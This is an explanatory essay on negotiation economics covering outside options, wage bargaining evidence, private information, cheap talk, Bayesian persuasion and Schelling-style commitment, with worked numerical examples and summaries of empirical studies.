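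People may also respond to alternatives that theory treats as irrelevant. Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse it. Both proposers and responders gradually demanded more as their own outside options improved. Equal splits became less common, and refusals became more likely when the two options were very unequal. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer the responder just enough to beat the responder's outside option, and the proposer's own option would matter only if it exceeded what was left. The subjects seemed instead to follow standards of fairness that took the options into account, but applied them inconsistently and in their own favour.

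A negotiator facing an ordinary person might therefore gain a little by mentioning a modest alternative, even if a perfectly rational opponent would ignore it. Mentioning it carries some risk, since the two sides may disagree about how much the alternative entitles the negotiator to.

### When the alternative is another buyer

So far, the rival's bid has been a fixed sum available to collect. More often the alternative is another negotiation, and its value depends on how that negotiation would go. Abreu and Manea study this case in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2025). A seller faces two buyers, one of whom values the good more highly. In each round the seller chooses a buyer to talk to, and either the seller or that buyer, picked at random, proposes a price. If the other refuses, the seller chooses again. Everyone knows both buyers' valuations and what happened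 in earlier rounds, and everyone is equally patient.

Suppose the machine is worth 100 to the first buyer and 90 to the second. If all three firms ignore the history of the talks and behave the same way in every round, there is essentially one equilibrium. As the firms lose less from delay, the price approaches 90 and the first buyer almost always gets the machine. A small probability that the seller turns to the second buyer is enough to push the price up from 80. If the machine is worth only 70 to the second buyer, the price is 80. The outside option principle gives the same two prices.

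Rational firms can, however, let their behaviour depend on the past. If they are also very patient, any price between 80 and 100 can be an equilibrium, whether the machine is worth 70 or 90 to the second buyer.

The low prices come from a lack of competition. Suppose everyone expects that when the seller fails to agree with a buyer, it will almost certainly return to the same buyer in the next round. That buyer can then refuse an offer with little risk of losing the machine. The price can fall to 80, even though another firm values the machine at 90. In some of these equilibria, the second buyer gets the machine.

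Prices above 90 depend on a threat of delay. The first buyer accepts a poor offer because, after a refusal, the seller would spend several fruitless rounds with the second buyer. This threat is credible in the equilibrium, even though carrying it out also delays the seller, because if the seller came back early, everyone would switch to an equilibrium less profitable for the seller, perhaps the one with a price of 90.

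Two restrictions are enough to restore the outside option principle. First, a failed meeting with a buyer must not enormously increase that buyer's chance of trading relative to the other buyer's. This rules out the prices that are too low. Second, the seller must never approach a buyer hoping the talks will fail. Adding this restriction rules out the prices that are too high. Abreu and Manea find both restrictions plausible but leave researchers to judge whether they fit a particular market.

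The range of possible prices is narrower if the seller meets buyers at random instead of choosing between them. With a second buyer at 70, the only possible price is 80. With one at 90, the price can be as high as 100 or as low as about 88.6, and it cannot be below 85.

A written offer of 90 is worth more to a cautious seller than the knowledge that another firm values the machine at 90, because the offer guarantees the seller 90. The other firm's interest raises the price to 90 only if the first buyer expects the seller to turn to that firm after a refusal. A seller might create this expectation by promising in advance to alternate between the buyers, provided that they believe the promise.

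### Unemployment as an alternative

Wages offer a test outside the laboratory, because governments and other employers often change workers' alternatives. Many models of the labour market treat unemployment as the worker's no-deal payoff and apply Nash's formula. In 2008 the economists Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom argued instead that once a worker and an employer have found each other, both usually lose by separating, so the credible threat is to prolong the bargaining rather than walk away. The wage then depends less on what the worker would get by leaving.

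Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), tested the conventional view using Austrian reforms in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised unemployment benefits only for people with certain previous salaries, by as much as 28% in 1985. The researchers compared the wage growth of employed workers who had become eligible for higher benefits with that of workers whose benefits had not changed. Austria suits the test because even workers who quit can claim full benefits after 28 days.

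Nash's formula predicts a large effect. Jäger and colleagues set the worker's bargaining weight at 0.1, based on studies of how much wages rise when a firm becomes more productive. The other 90% of the weight in the wage falls on the worker's outside option. They estimate that a worker who loses a job will spend about 10% of the following period unemployed, counting the near future more heavily. An extra dollar of benefits therefore adds 10 cents to the outside option directly. But the worker's wages in later jobs should also rise, which improves the outside option further. If *s* is the rise in the wage for each extra dollar of benefits,

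*s* = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9*s*),

so *s* is a little under one half. Jäger and colleagues put the prediction at $0.48, or $0.24 after allowing for such complications as the limited duration of benefits.

The actual response was less than $0.01, and the preferred estimates rule out anything above $0.03. It was also close to zero among workers who were likely to be unemployed for a long time, for whom benefits should matter most. Slow adjustment does not seem to be the reason, because wages still had not responded after two years. Nash's formula could fit the result if workers had all the bargaining power, but wages would then follow firms' productivity much more closely than they do.

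The outside option principle predicts a response of zero for people who prefer their jobs to unemployment, since they would not carry out a threat to quit. We would also expect zero if firms set wages without bargaining. The result for workers hired out of unemployment is harder to explain with the principle. These workers can continue to draw benefits while they negotiate, so benefits are an impasse payoff, and higher benefits should raise their pay, but Jäger and colleagues found little effect on them either.

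### Job offers as an alternative

Another job is a more credible alternative than unemployment. Suppose a worker produces 100 a day for an employer and earns 80. A rival that could pay at most 70 does not affect the wage. If the rival could pay up to 90, the employer must raise the wage to 90 to keep the worker. If the rival could pay 110, the worker leaves. Guo (2023), in *The Response of Wages to Rejected Offers*, derives these three cases from models in which employers compete for a worker as if at an auction. The first two match the outside option principle, with the current wage as the threshold.

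The effect of job offers on wages is difficult to measure because whatever attracts other employers may also make the worker more valuable to the current one. Caldwell and Harmon (2019), in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, looked for something that changes only what workers know about other jobs. People often hear about vacancies from former colleagues, so the researchers used monthly records of Danish employees from 2008 to 2016 to count the new positions at the firms where each worker's former colleagues now worked. Two people in the same occupation at the same firm could have very different networks.

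Ten additional positions in a worker's network made the worker 15% more likely to change jobs that month, from a base rate of roughly 1%. Almost all the additional moves were to firms where the worker had a former colleague. Earnings rose by about $50 over the year. That average is tiny, but most workers did not renegotiate at all. If the whole gain went to those whose pay rose because of the new positions, each of them received about 11% more base pay. Moving also required a larger improvement in the network than getting a raise did, as we would expect if some workers used offers to get a raise and stayed.

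People who stayed with their employers gained about 20% as much as people who moved. That figure would be zero if firms never adjusted pay to individual alternatives, and 100% if wages followed the market. The effect was almost five times as large for professionals as for the least skilled workers. *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?* (Lachowska and colleagues) found a similar pattern among people with two jobs. When the second job began to pay more, workers in the top quarter of the wage distribution got higher pay in their main job. Workers in the bottom quarter got no significant raise and were more likely to leave.

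More recent research from Germany shows that an outside offer seldom leads to a better deal. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, surveyed 772 firms and nearly 10,000 full-time workers. More than 80% of the firms were willing to raise the base pay of an experienced employee or manager who had received an outside offer, without changing the person's tasks. The typical firm would raise pay by about 6% for experienced staff and 10% for managers. Yet only 9% of workers who had received an offer in the previous six months moved, and 13% of those who stayed won a raise, so roughly four in five workers with an offer got neither a new job nor a raise.

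Guo found no significant effect in American survey data. Workers who had rejected every offer they received over four months earned no more afterwards than similar workers who had received none, and the result was the same after eight months. The German and American findings are closer than they seem, because if 13% of the German workers who stayed got a raise of 7%, the average raise for all who stayed would be only about 0.9%. Guo accepts that some renegotiation may occur and concludes only that it has no significant aggregate effect. Many American workers may also have already earned as much as their employers could afford to pay.

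An offer with a higher salary may not be a better alternative. In *Why Workers Stay*, Caldwell asked German workers about moving to specific firms and found that most would refuse even for a substantial raise. Their answers imply a switching cost of 7% to 18% of annual pay. For a worker who earns 80 and has a switching cost of 10%, an offer of 85 is worth only 77. An employer who knows this can safely decline to match the offer.

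Alternatives can also affect pay where nobody bargains individually. *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, a 2026 paper by Caldwell and Oehlsen, combines randomised changes in Uber drivers' pay with differences in their access to a competing platform. Access to a competitor nearly doubled the drivers' responsiveness to Uber's pay. From this, Caldwell and Oehlsen calculate that a profit-maximising company would keep about 50% of the value of a driver's work, down from 68%. The drivers do not need to threaten anyone, because a company that pays badly loses more of their work when they have an alternative.

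### When it pays to improve or advertise an alternative

Under the outside option principle, improving an alternative does not improve the deal until the alternative is better than the expected deal. Raising the rival's bid from 65 to 75 leaves the machine's price at 80. Raising it from 75 to 90 increases the price to 90, and each further unit on the bid adds one unit to the price. An impasse payoff has no such threshold. An extra 10 from renting out the machine adds 5 to the price, whatever the initial rent. A seller who can find only mediocre rival bids may therefore do better to reduce its own cost of waiting, though a mediocre bid still has some value as insurance if the talks might collapse.

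Revealing an alternative helps when it is good enough to leave for and the other side does not know about it. A buyer who does not know about the seller's other bid of 90 may refuse to go above 80. The seller then accepts the 90, and the buyer loses a deal that would have gained it 10. Both firms do better if the seller can show the buyer that bid in writing. Showing a bid of 70 will not move a well-informed buyer, and it could hurt the seller if the buyer had suspected a better one.

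A stronger alternative can hurt its owner when a deal needs only a majority. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, compare voting rules in a model where talks may break down after any failed round. A party with a higher no-deal payoff always gets more if everyone must agree, but may get less under majority rule. Suppose three firms can share 90 if two of them agree, and a breakdown would leave one firm with 30 and the others with 10 each. A firm looking for a partner will usually prefer one that would settle for little more than 10, so the firm with the best alternative is the most likely to be left out.

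## What is it worth to read the other side, or to mislead it?

Most of the examples so far assume that the two firms know each other's reservation values. Real negotiators usually have to guess, so they can gain by guessing well or by making the other side guess badly. In simple cases we can calculate the size of these gains.

### A seller that can read buyers

Suppose a seller loses nothing by giving up an item, and the buyer's reservation value (its "value" from here on) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller names a single price, which the buyer takes or leaves. At a price *p*, the chance of a sale is (100 − *p*)/100, so the seller earns *p*(100 − *p*)/100 on average. The best price is 50, which half of all buyers accept, so the seller earns 25 on average.

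If the seller knew each buyer's value, it could charge slightly less than that value and sell to everyone, earning 50 on average. Half of the extra 25 comes from buyers with values above 50, who previously gained 25 each on average and now gain almost nothing. The other half comes from buyers with values below 50, who previously left without a deal and so had no gain to lose.

The result depends on the seller's ability to make a final offer. If the two sides take turns making offers, are equally patient and both know the buyer's value, Rubinstein's model splits that value evenly, and the seller earns 25 on average. A seller who knows each buyer's value but has to haggle therefore earns no more on average than a seller who doesn't know it but whose first price is final.

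Reading buyers is also worth little when they are similar. If their values all lie between 90 and 100, a seller who can't tell them apart charges 90 and sells to everybody. Reading them perfectly would raise the seller's average earnings only to 95.

### Imperfect reading

A seller is more likely to know a buyer's value roughly than exactly. Suppose it can tell only whether the value is above or below 50. It still charges the upper group 50 but now charges the lower group 25, and half of the lower group accept. Both sides gain. If the seller can tell which quarter of the range each value falls in, it earns even more, but buyers as a whole are worse off than when it knew nothing.

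| What the seller knows about the buyer's value | Seller's average gain | Buyers' average gain | Average gain lost through missed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it lies between 0 and 100 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Which half of the range it is in | 31.3 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| Which quarter of the range it is in | 39.1 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| The exact value | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) works out what a seller who sets prices and its buyers can each gain when the seller gets extra information about the buyers. Three limits always apply. Buyers cannot lose on average, because they can refuse to buy. The seller cannot earn less than it would by ignoring the information and charging everyone the same price. The two sides together cannot gain more than the whole surplus. The paper proves that every combination of gains within these limits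 is possible with some kind of information. In our example, the seller can end up with anything from 25 to 50, and buyers with anything from nothing to 25.

Buyers can receive all the benefit of information that the seller holds. Suppose that half of 100 buyers have a value of 40 and half have a value of 100. The best single price is 100, which earns the seller 5,000 and leaves the buyers with no gain. Now suppose somebody sorts the buyers into two groups, and the seller can set a price for each. The first group contains all 50 low-value buyers and about 33 of the high-value buyers. The seller would earn about 3,333 from this group by charging either 40 or 100, so it loses nothing by charging 40. It charges 100 to the second group, the remaining 17 or so high-value buyers, and earns about 1,667. The seller's total is still 5,000, but the high-value buyers in the first group save 60 each,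 or about 2,000 altogether. Putting slightly fewer high-value buyers in the first group would make 40 the more profitable price there.

A seller that commissions its own research would ask for buyers' exact values instead of sorting them this way, and would earn 7,000. Bergemann and colleagues point out that buyers might hesitate to reveal their values even to an intermediary that wanted to help them, because the scheme only works if people with the same value pay different prices.

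### When both sides have something to hide

So far only the buyer's value has been private. If the seller's value is private too, the two sides may fail to trade even when both could gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can entirely prevent this if both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider subsidises them. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each could lie anywhere in a known interval, and that the intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.

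The *revelation principle* makes it easier to prove a theorem about every possible form of haggling. A broker could ask each side for its value in confidence, work out what each would have done in the original haggling, and impose the result. If a buyer could gain by lying to the broker, it could have gained by behaving differently in the original haggling, so it was not following its best plan there. We therefore need to consider only brokers to whom both sides have reason to tell the truth.

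Suppose such a broker wants every worthwhile deal to happen. It can make the buyer honest by charging it the seller's value, so that the buyer can never improve its price by exaggerating or understating its own value. For the same reason, the broker pays the seller the buyer's value. If the seller's value is 60 and the buyer's is 100, the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 100. Each side gains the entire surplus of 40, and the broker loses 40.

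Entry fees cannot recover the broker's loss, as *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains. The fees must be low enough for even the least eager buyer and seller to take part, which makes them too small to cover the loss. A cleverer scheme would not help, because any scheme that secures every worthwhile deal gives each side the same expected gains, apart from a fixed fee. When both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the least eager participants expect to gain nothing, so the broker cannot charge a fee. It needs an average subsidy of 1/6, which equals the two sides' average combined gain from trading.

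Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's conditions are not met. If everyone knows that the seller's value is at most 70 and the buyer's at least 90, a fixed price of 80 secures every deal. A fixed price between the two values also works when both values are known and only each side's patience is secret. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The intervals overlap, but a price of 2 always produces a deal when one is worthwhile, because neither side can have a value between its two. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they would pay.

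Private knowledge of an item's quality can cause a worse problem. Suppose a used car is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, who knows the figure, and one and a half times as much to a buyer, who doesn't know it. At a price of 60, only owners of cars worth less than 60 to them will sell. Those cars are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer should refuse. The same reasoning rules out every other price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no more elaborate procedure can make any trade possible in this case, although every car is worth more to the buyer. An owner with expert knowledge would do better if they could prove what they know.

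### How much do the secrets cost?

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple bargaining game in which the loss is easy to calculate. The buyer and seller have independent values that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each writes down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is higher than the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, there is no deal.

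Honesty is a poor strategy in this game. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. A buyer with a value of 0.8 therefore offers about 0.62. An honest offer of 0.8 would succeed 83% of the time but earn the buyer only 0.11 on average. The lower offer succeeds 55% of the time but earns an average of 0.15, because the buyer pays much less when it gets a deal.

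These plans produce a deal only if the buyer's offer is at least the seller's:

2*b*/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2*s*/3 + 1/4, or *b* − *s* ≥ 1/4.

If the seller's value is 0.2 and the buyer's is 0.8, they trade at 0.5. If the values are 0.4 and 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers only about 0.48, so no trade happens and they lose a surplus of 0.2.

To find the average loss, let *g* be the difference *b* − *s*. Small differences are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a positive difference *g* is 1 − *g*. If every worthwhile deal happened, the average gain would be the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The bargainers trade only when *g* is at least 1/4, so their average gain is the integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. They therefore lose 5/32 of the possible gain, or about 16%. They lose a larger share of the deals, since only 28% of pairs trade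 and 50% could gain from trading, but the missed deals are the least valuable ones.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any other voluntary bargaining game does better on average with these values. Keeping the loss this small requires the bargainers to leave without a deal in 7 cases out of 32, even though their two prices reveal that a deal would have been worthwhile. If they expected a second chance, they would name more extreme prices in the first round. The theorem also covers longer negotiations, where some of the loss comes from delay instead of lost deals.

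We can use the same game to estimate what exaggeration is worth. If the buyer always writes down its true value and the seller knows this, the seller does best by asking for 2*s*/3 + 1/3.

| Behaviour | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides are honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| The buyer is honest and the seller exaggerates | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 |
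| Both exaggerate, as in the equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

Exaggerating to an honest buyer raises the seller's gain by a third and cuts the buyer's by more than half. When the buyer learns to exaggerate too, the seller is worse off than if both had been honest. Most of the profit from bluffing in this game therefore depends on the other side being worse at it.

Reading the buyer is worth more than bluffing. A seller that knew the buyer's exact value and could make a final offer would capture the whole 1/6. No worthwhile deal would fail, because the seller would know both sides' values.

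### Used cars

We rarely know how much real negotiators lose, because nobody records their reservation values. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, estimated them for American car dealers. At wholesale auctions, a seller sets a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is below it, the auction house has the highest bidder and the seller haggle by telephone. Larsen had records of about 265,000 of these negotiations, including every offer and the talks that failed. He estimated the distribution of buyers' values from the auction prices, and used the sellers' reactions to the highest bid to put upper and lower bounds on the sellers' values.

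About 35% of the car negotiations in *The losses from failed negotiations* (Larsen, 2019) failed. Larsen estimates that 17% to 24% of all negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, so about half or more of the failures were sales that could have benefited both sides. He puts the possible gains at $2,400 to $5,000 for the average car, of which the two sides lost 12% to 23%.

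The percentage lost is close to the 16% in the Chatterjee and Samuelson game, but the explanation is different. Larsen calculated the results these dealers could have achieved under the best possible procedure, given that each side's information is private. That procedure would have lost only about $9 to $59 a car, because the deals it misses would have gained the two sides almost nothing. The actual haggling fell short of it by $377 to $1,123 for cars sold by dealers, and by $223 to $834 for cars sold by large institutions such as rental companies. Private information therefore made only a small part of the loss unavoidable.

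Larsen suggests several possible causes of the loss. The dealers may have settled into an inefficient pattern of behaviour, or alternating offers may be a bad way to bargain when both sides have secrets. The ideal procedure may also be impractical, since its designer has to know the distribution of everybody's values. Some of the loss seems recoverable. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang found that the auction houses' best telephone mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst, mainly because they helped the two sides agree faster.

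### Talk that costs nothing

A bluff about a reservation value works only if the other side believes it. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates when such statements are believable with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would enjoy a demanding job only when she is able, and an easy job only when she is not, she has no reason to lie and the employer can just ask her. If she wants the demanding job either way because it pays more, she will claim to be able whatever the truth is, and the employer learns nothing.

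A rational buyer usually ignores a seller's claim that it cannot accept less than 90, because any seller would like the buyer to believe it. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that when the two sides' interests are completely opposed, talk leaves both where they would have been without it.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate but only up to a point. They found that the speaker in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies. For example, suppose a supplier knows how much capacity a customer needs, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and would like the customer to buy 10 more than that. An exact figure is not believable, because the supplier would always add 10. But the supplier can credibly say whether the need is above or below 30. Customers who hear "below" buy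 15, the middle of that range, and customers who hear "above" buy 65. If the true need is exactly 30, the supplier would like to sell 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the need is only 20, it would like to sell 30, so it prefers the honest answer to an exaggeration that would sell 65. (The calculation assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of the error.)

The ranges widen as interests diverge. If the supplier wanted to sell 25 more than the customer needed, it could not say anything credible.

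Cheap talk can still help in a price negotiation when a statement has a drawback as well as a benefit. A seller who hints at being in a hurry attracts more buyers but lower offers, so only a seller who really is in a hurry should want to hint at it. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) found this pattern in millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower than other items, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell.

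Comparisons can be believable too. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller doesn't care which one it sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. In his example, telling the customer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the customer.

### Choosing what the other side will learn

A persuader can do better by controlling the evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt, and will convict if her estimate rises to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to hold but must report its result honestly. The judge knows all this and updates her beliefs using Bayes's rule.

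A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge sees that an incriminated defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty and convicts, so the conviction rate is 60%.

No investigation can raise it further. Before the judge sees any evidence, the average of the beliefs she might end up with must equal her starting belief of 30%. If she reaches at least 50% in a fraction *q* of cases, the average is at least 0.5*q*, so *q* cannot exceed 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The limit depends heavily on the listener's starting belief. Someone who starts at 45% and acts at 50% will act at most 90% of the time, while someone who starts at 10% and needs 90% will act at most 11% of the time.

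The prosecutor's advantage comes from being bound to report the result. If he could say whatever he liked after seeing the result, he would always say "guilty", the judge would ignore him, and nobody would be convicted. If he could hide evidence but not forge it, a sceptical judge would treat missing evidence as a sign of innocence and convict only the 30% whose guilt the prosecutor proved. A seller is in the prosecutor's position when it commissions an inspection from an independent firm, chooses what the firm will test, and agrees in advance to publish the report.

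This kind of persuasion does not make the judge's decisions worse on average. Without any evidence, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she convicts 60 people, 30 of them correctly, and correctly acquits the other 40. She is again right in 70 cases, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information.

### Real listeners

People who do not follow Bayes's rule can be easier to persuade. One common error is *correlation neglect*, treating several reports from the same source as if they were independent. Suppose the prosecutor presents one finding twice in different words, and the judge counts it as two findings. The prosecutor can now use an investigation that incriminates about 65% of the innocent, and the conviction rate rises to 76%. With ten versions of the same finding, it reaches 94%. Levy and colleagues showed in 2022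 that a persuader can move such a listener to essentially any belief by sending enough suitably correlated signals, a general result discussed in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*.

A persuader can also reinterpret facts that everyone already knows, such as good sales figures. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) assume that people find an interpretation more convincing when it explains the facts better. This limits the persuader, because an interpretation that fits the facts very well tends to leave people's beliefs closer to where they started. But *Tailored Stories* shows that if a persuader prepares a different interpretation for each possible result, the listener's beliefs no longer have to average out to the starting belief. A negotiator who would call high sales proof of a strong product and low sales proof of untapped demand is using this method, and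 the 60% limit does not apply to a listener who accepts both stories.

The judge would be harder to persuade if she regarded a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. If she required an 80% probability of guilt to convict, the highest possible conviction rate would fall to 37.5%. Mistaken beliefs can also protect a listener. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), a naive listener who underestimates how often the persuader shares his interests does better than a listener with accurate beliefs, although one who overestimates it is easier to mislead.

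In laboratory experiments, both speakers and listeners depart from the theory. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) review earlier studies in which listeners trusted cheap talk too much and were not suspicious enough when a speaker withheld evidence. In their own experiment, they varied how firmly speakers were bound to a reporting plan and whether speakers could lie. People generally responded in the direction the theory predicts. But some speakers gained nothing from being able to bind themselves, because they chose the same plan they would have used otherwise. A real persuader may therefore fall well short of 60% because he is unskilled, even if his audience is gullible.

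People also lie less than they profitably could. Farrell and Rabin mention an experiment in which subjects who could talk before bargaining achieved more of the possible gains than the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem allows. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would pay.

### What the other side can do

The simplest defence against a skilled reader is to say little. If buyers give nothing away, the seller in the first example has to go back to charging 50, and its average gain falls from 50 to 25. But a buyer with a value of 40 would gain by proving that its budget is below 50, since the seller would then cut the price to 25. It should not prove that its value is exactly 40, because the seller would then charge 40. Buyers with higher values can stay silent and still pay 50. Silence does not protect a buyer if the seller can work out its value from past purchases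 or public accounts.

A fixed price protects people who are bad at haggling, provided neither side can reopen it. Suppose the buyer and seller in the Chatterjee and Samuelson setting must either trade at 0.5 or leave. Neither can gain by bluffing or by reading the other. Together they secure 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% in the best bargaining equilibrium. Each side gains 0.063 on average, which is a little less than each of two expert bluffers would get, but much more than the 0.037 that an honest buyer gets from an expert seller.

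A listener can also insist on checking. If the judge orders her own accurate investigation, her verdict is right every time instead of 70% of the time. When the other side holds the evidence, a rule against lying helps, though less than an independent check. Fréchette and colleagues found that speakers revealed more when they could withhold information but not misreport it, even in a case where theory predicts no difference. Under such a rule, the listener has to remember to ask why something is missing.

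Competing offers limit how much even a perfect reader can gain. Suppose buyers in the first example can get an identical item elsewhere for 30. A seller that cannot read buyers now charges 30 (or a fraction less) and earns 21 on average. A seller that reads every buyer perfectly cannot charge anyone more than 30 either, and earns 25.5 on average. The value of perfect reading falls from 25 to 4.5, all of it from sales to people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

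Competition has a similar effect when both sides have private information. Ausubel and colleagues describe markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, in which a single price balances supply and demand. Doubling the number of traders on each side roughly halves the amount by which each trader misstates its value, and cuts the loss caused by private information to about a quarter. In *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, Larsen and Zhang (2021) found that buyers and sellers in the used-car auctions had similar bargaining power on average, but that sellers had much more when several buyers were competing for the car.

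Competing arguments are less reliable than competing offers. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that rival persuaders tend to push each other towards interpretations that closely fit the known facts. These interpretations make the facts seem unsurprising, so the listener may learn very little from the facts, even when they should have changed her mind.

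## Can a negotiator make a refusal to give way believable?

A seller who says the machine is worth 90 to it is making a factual claim, which a sensible buyer will discount. The seller could instead admit that the machine is worth only 60 to it but say that it will still refuse any price below 90. The buyer has a different reason to doubt this, because if the buyer holds firm at 80, the seller would rather accept than lose the sale.

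### Giving up the freedom to concede

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the surest way to make someone believe a refusal is to make it true. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather go without the house. The bet has lowered his reservation value to $16,000. A seller who sees the bet and values the house at less than that does best to accept $16,000.

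The seller can weaken the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel it and threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. Schelling suggested that the buyer could bet with many people at once, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

Negotiators can also bind themselves by limiting their authority. Suppose a union wants $2 an hour and expects an offer of $1.60. Its leaders persuade the members that the firm can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would return with much less. The leaders would then lose control of the members, or their jobs, if they settled for $1.60. Similarly, if a company's directors authorise an agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot pay more, and a seller who knows this gains nothing by arguing.

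The wording of a demand also affects whether a refusal is believable. A union would struggle to explain why it could accept $2.07½ but never $2.02¼. But if it demands pay rises in line with the cost of living, it has a principle to defend, and the other side can see that a concession would damage that principle as well as lower the wage.

Schelling wrote that intelligence, skill in debate, wealth and strength are "by no means universal advantages in bargaining situations" and are often disadvantages. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as stubborn as someone who really is stubborn. A man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threat cannot deter a person too dim to understand it, and a government too weak to collect taxes may receive aid that a stronger one would not.

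He attached five caveats to his examples. A commitment is useless unless the other side knows about it and believes it. It is difficult to establish, and neither side can be quite sure how strong it is. The other side may also be able to commit itself. The two sides rarely have equal opportunities to do so, since a democratic government can use public opinion to bind itself in ways that a totalitarian one cannot. Finally, a negotiator may commit to a demand that the other side cannot meet, so that both lose the deal.

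### When both sides commit

Schelling illustrated the danger with two people who bargain by post, in a culture where certain words make an offer absolutely binding. Each can sign such a letter before the other's arrives. If the buyer has written "$16,000" and the seller "$19,000", there is no sale, even though both would have preferred a deal.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 how strong the temptation to commit in advance can be. Pei (2025) restates the core of their argument in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. Suppose two firms have 100 to divide and will split it evenly if neither commits. Either can pay 1 beforehand to commit to a minimum share. Committing to 50 or less is pointless, because a firm does at least as well by staying flexible and saving the 1.

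Committing to 70 is also a mistake. The firm would do better to commit to 100 with a probability of 70% and stay flexible otherwise, which earns 85 on average against a flexible opponent instead of 70. Demanding 70 has no advantage against an opponent that has committed to more than half, because the two demands clash just as they would if the firm demanded 100. The same reasoning rules out every demand below 100.

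Each firm therefore either demands everything or stays flexible. In one equilibrium, one firm commits and the other gives it the whole 100. In the equilibrium where both firms behave alike, each commits with 98% probability, and they lose the entire surplus about 96% of the time. Making commitment cheaper makes this loss more likely.

Attempts to commit may also fail, for example if the union's members do not get angry enough. Suppose each attempt works half the time. Each firm then does better by trying, whatever the other does, so both try. A quarter of the time both succeed and the deal is lost. Each firm gets 36.5 on average, compared with 50 if neither had tried. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, note that such clashes may be unavoidable when commitments are cheap, irreversible, uncertain to succeed and possible only before the talks begin.

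Vincent Crawford had already studied a version in 1982 where negotiators can back down but are hurt by doing so. Both sides announce demands before they know how much backing down would hurt them. If the demands clash, each side learns this about itself, but not about the other, and decides whether to back down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes Crawford's most surprising result, that every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement when backing down is *unlikely* to hurt much. Bold demands are tempting in that case, because the other side will probably be able to back down. If both sides reason this way, occasionally both will find backing down too harmful and they will not reach an agreement.

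These losses depend on how long commitments last. In Miettinen and Perea's model, negotiators take turns making offers, and commitments lapse after each round. The proposer saves the cost of committing, while the other side commits to the largest share the proposer would still concede, and they agree at once. With many rounds, negligible commitment costs and discount factors of 0.9, the ability to commit lowers the price of the machine from 81.05 to 78.95 when the seller proposes first, a gain of only about 2 for the buyer.

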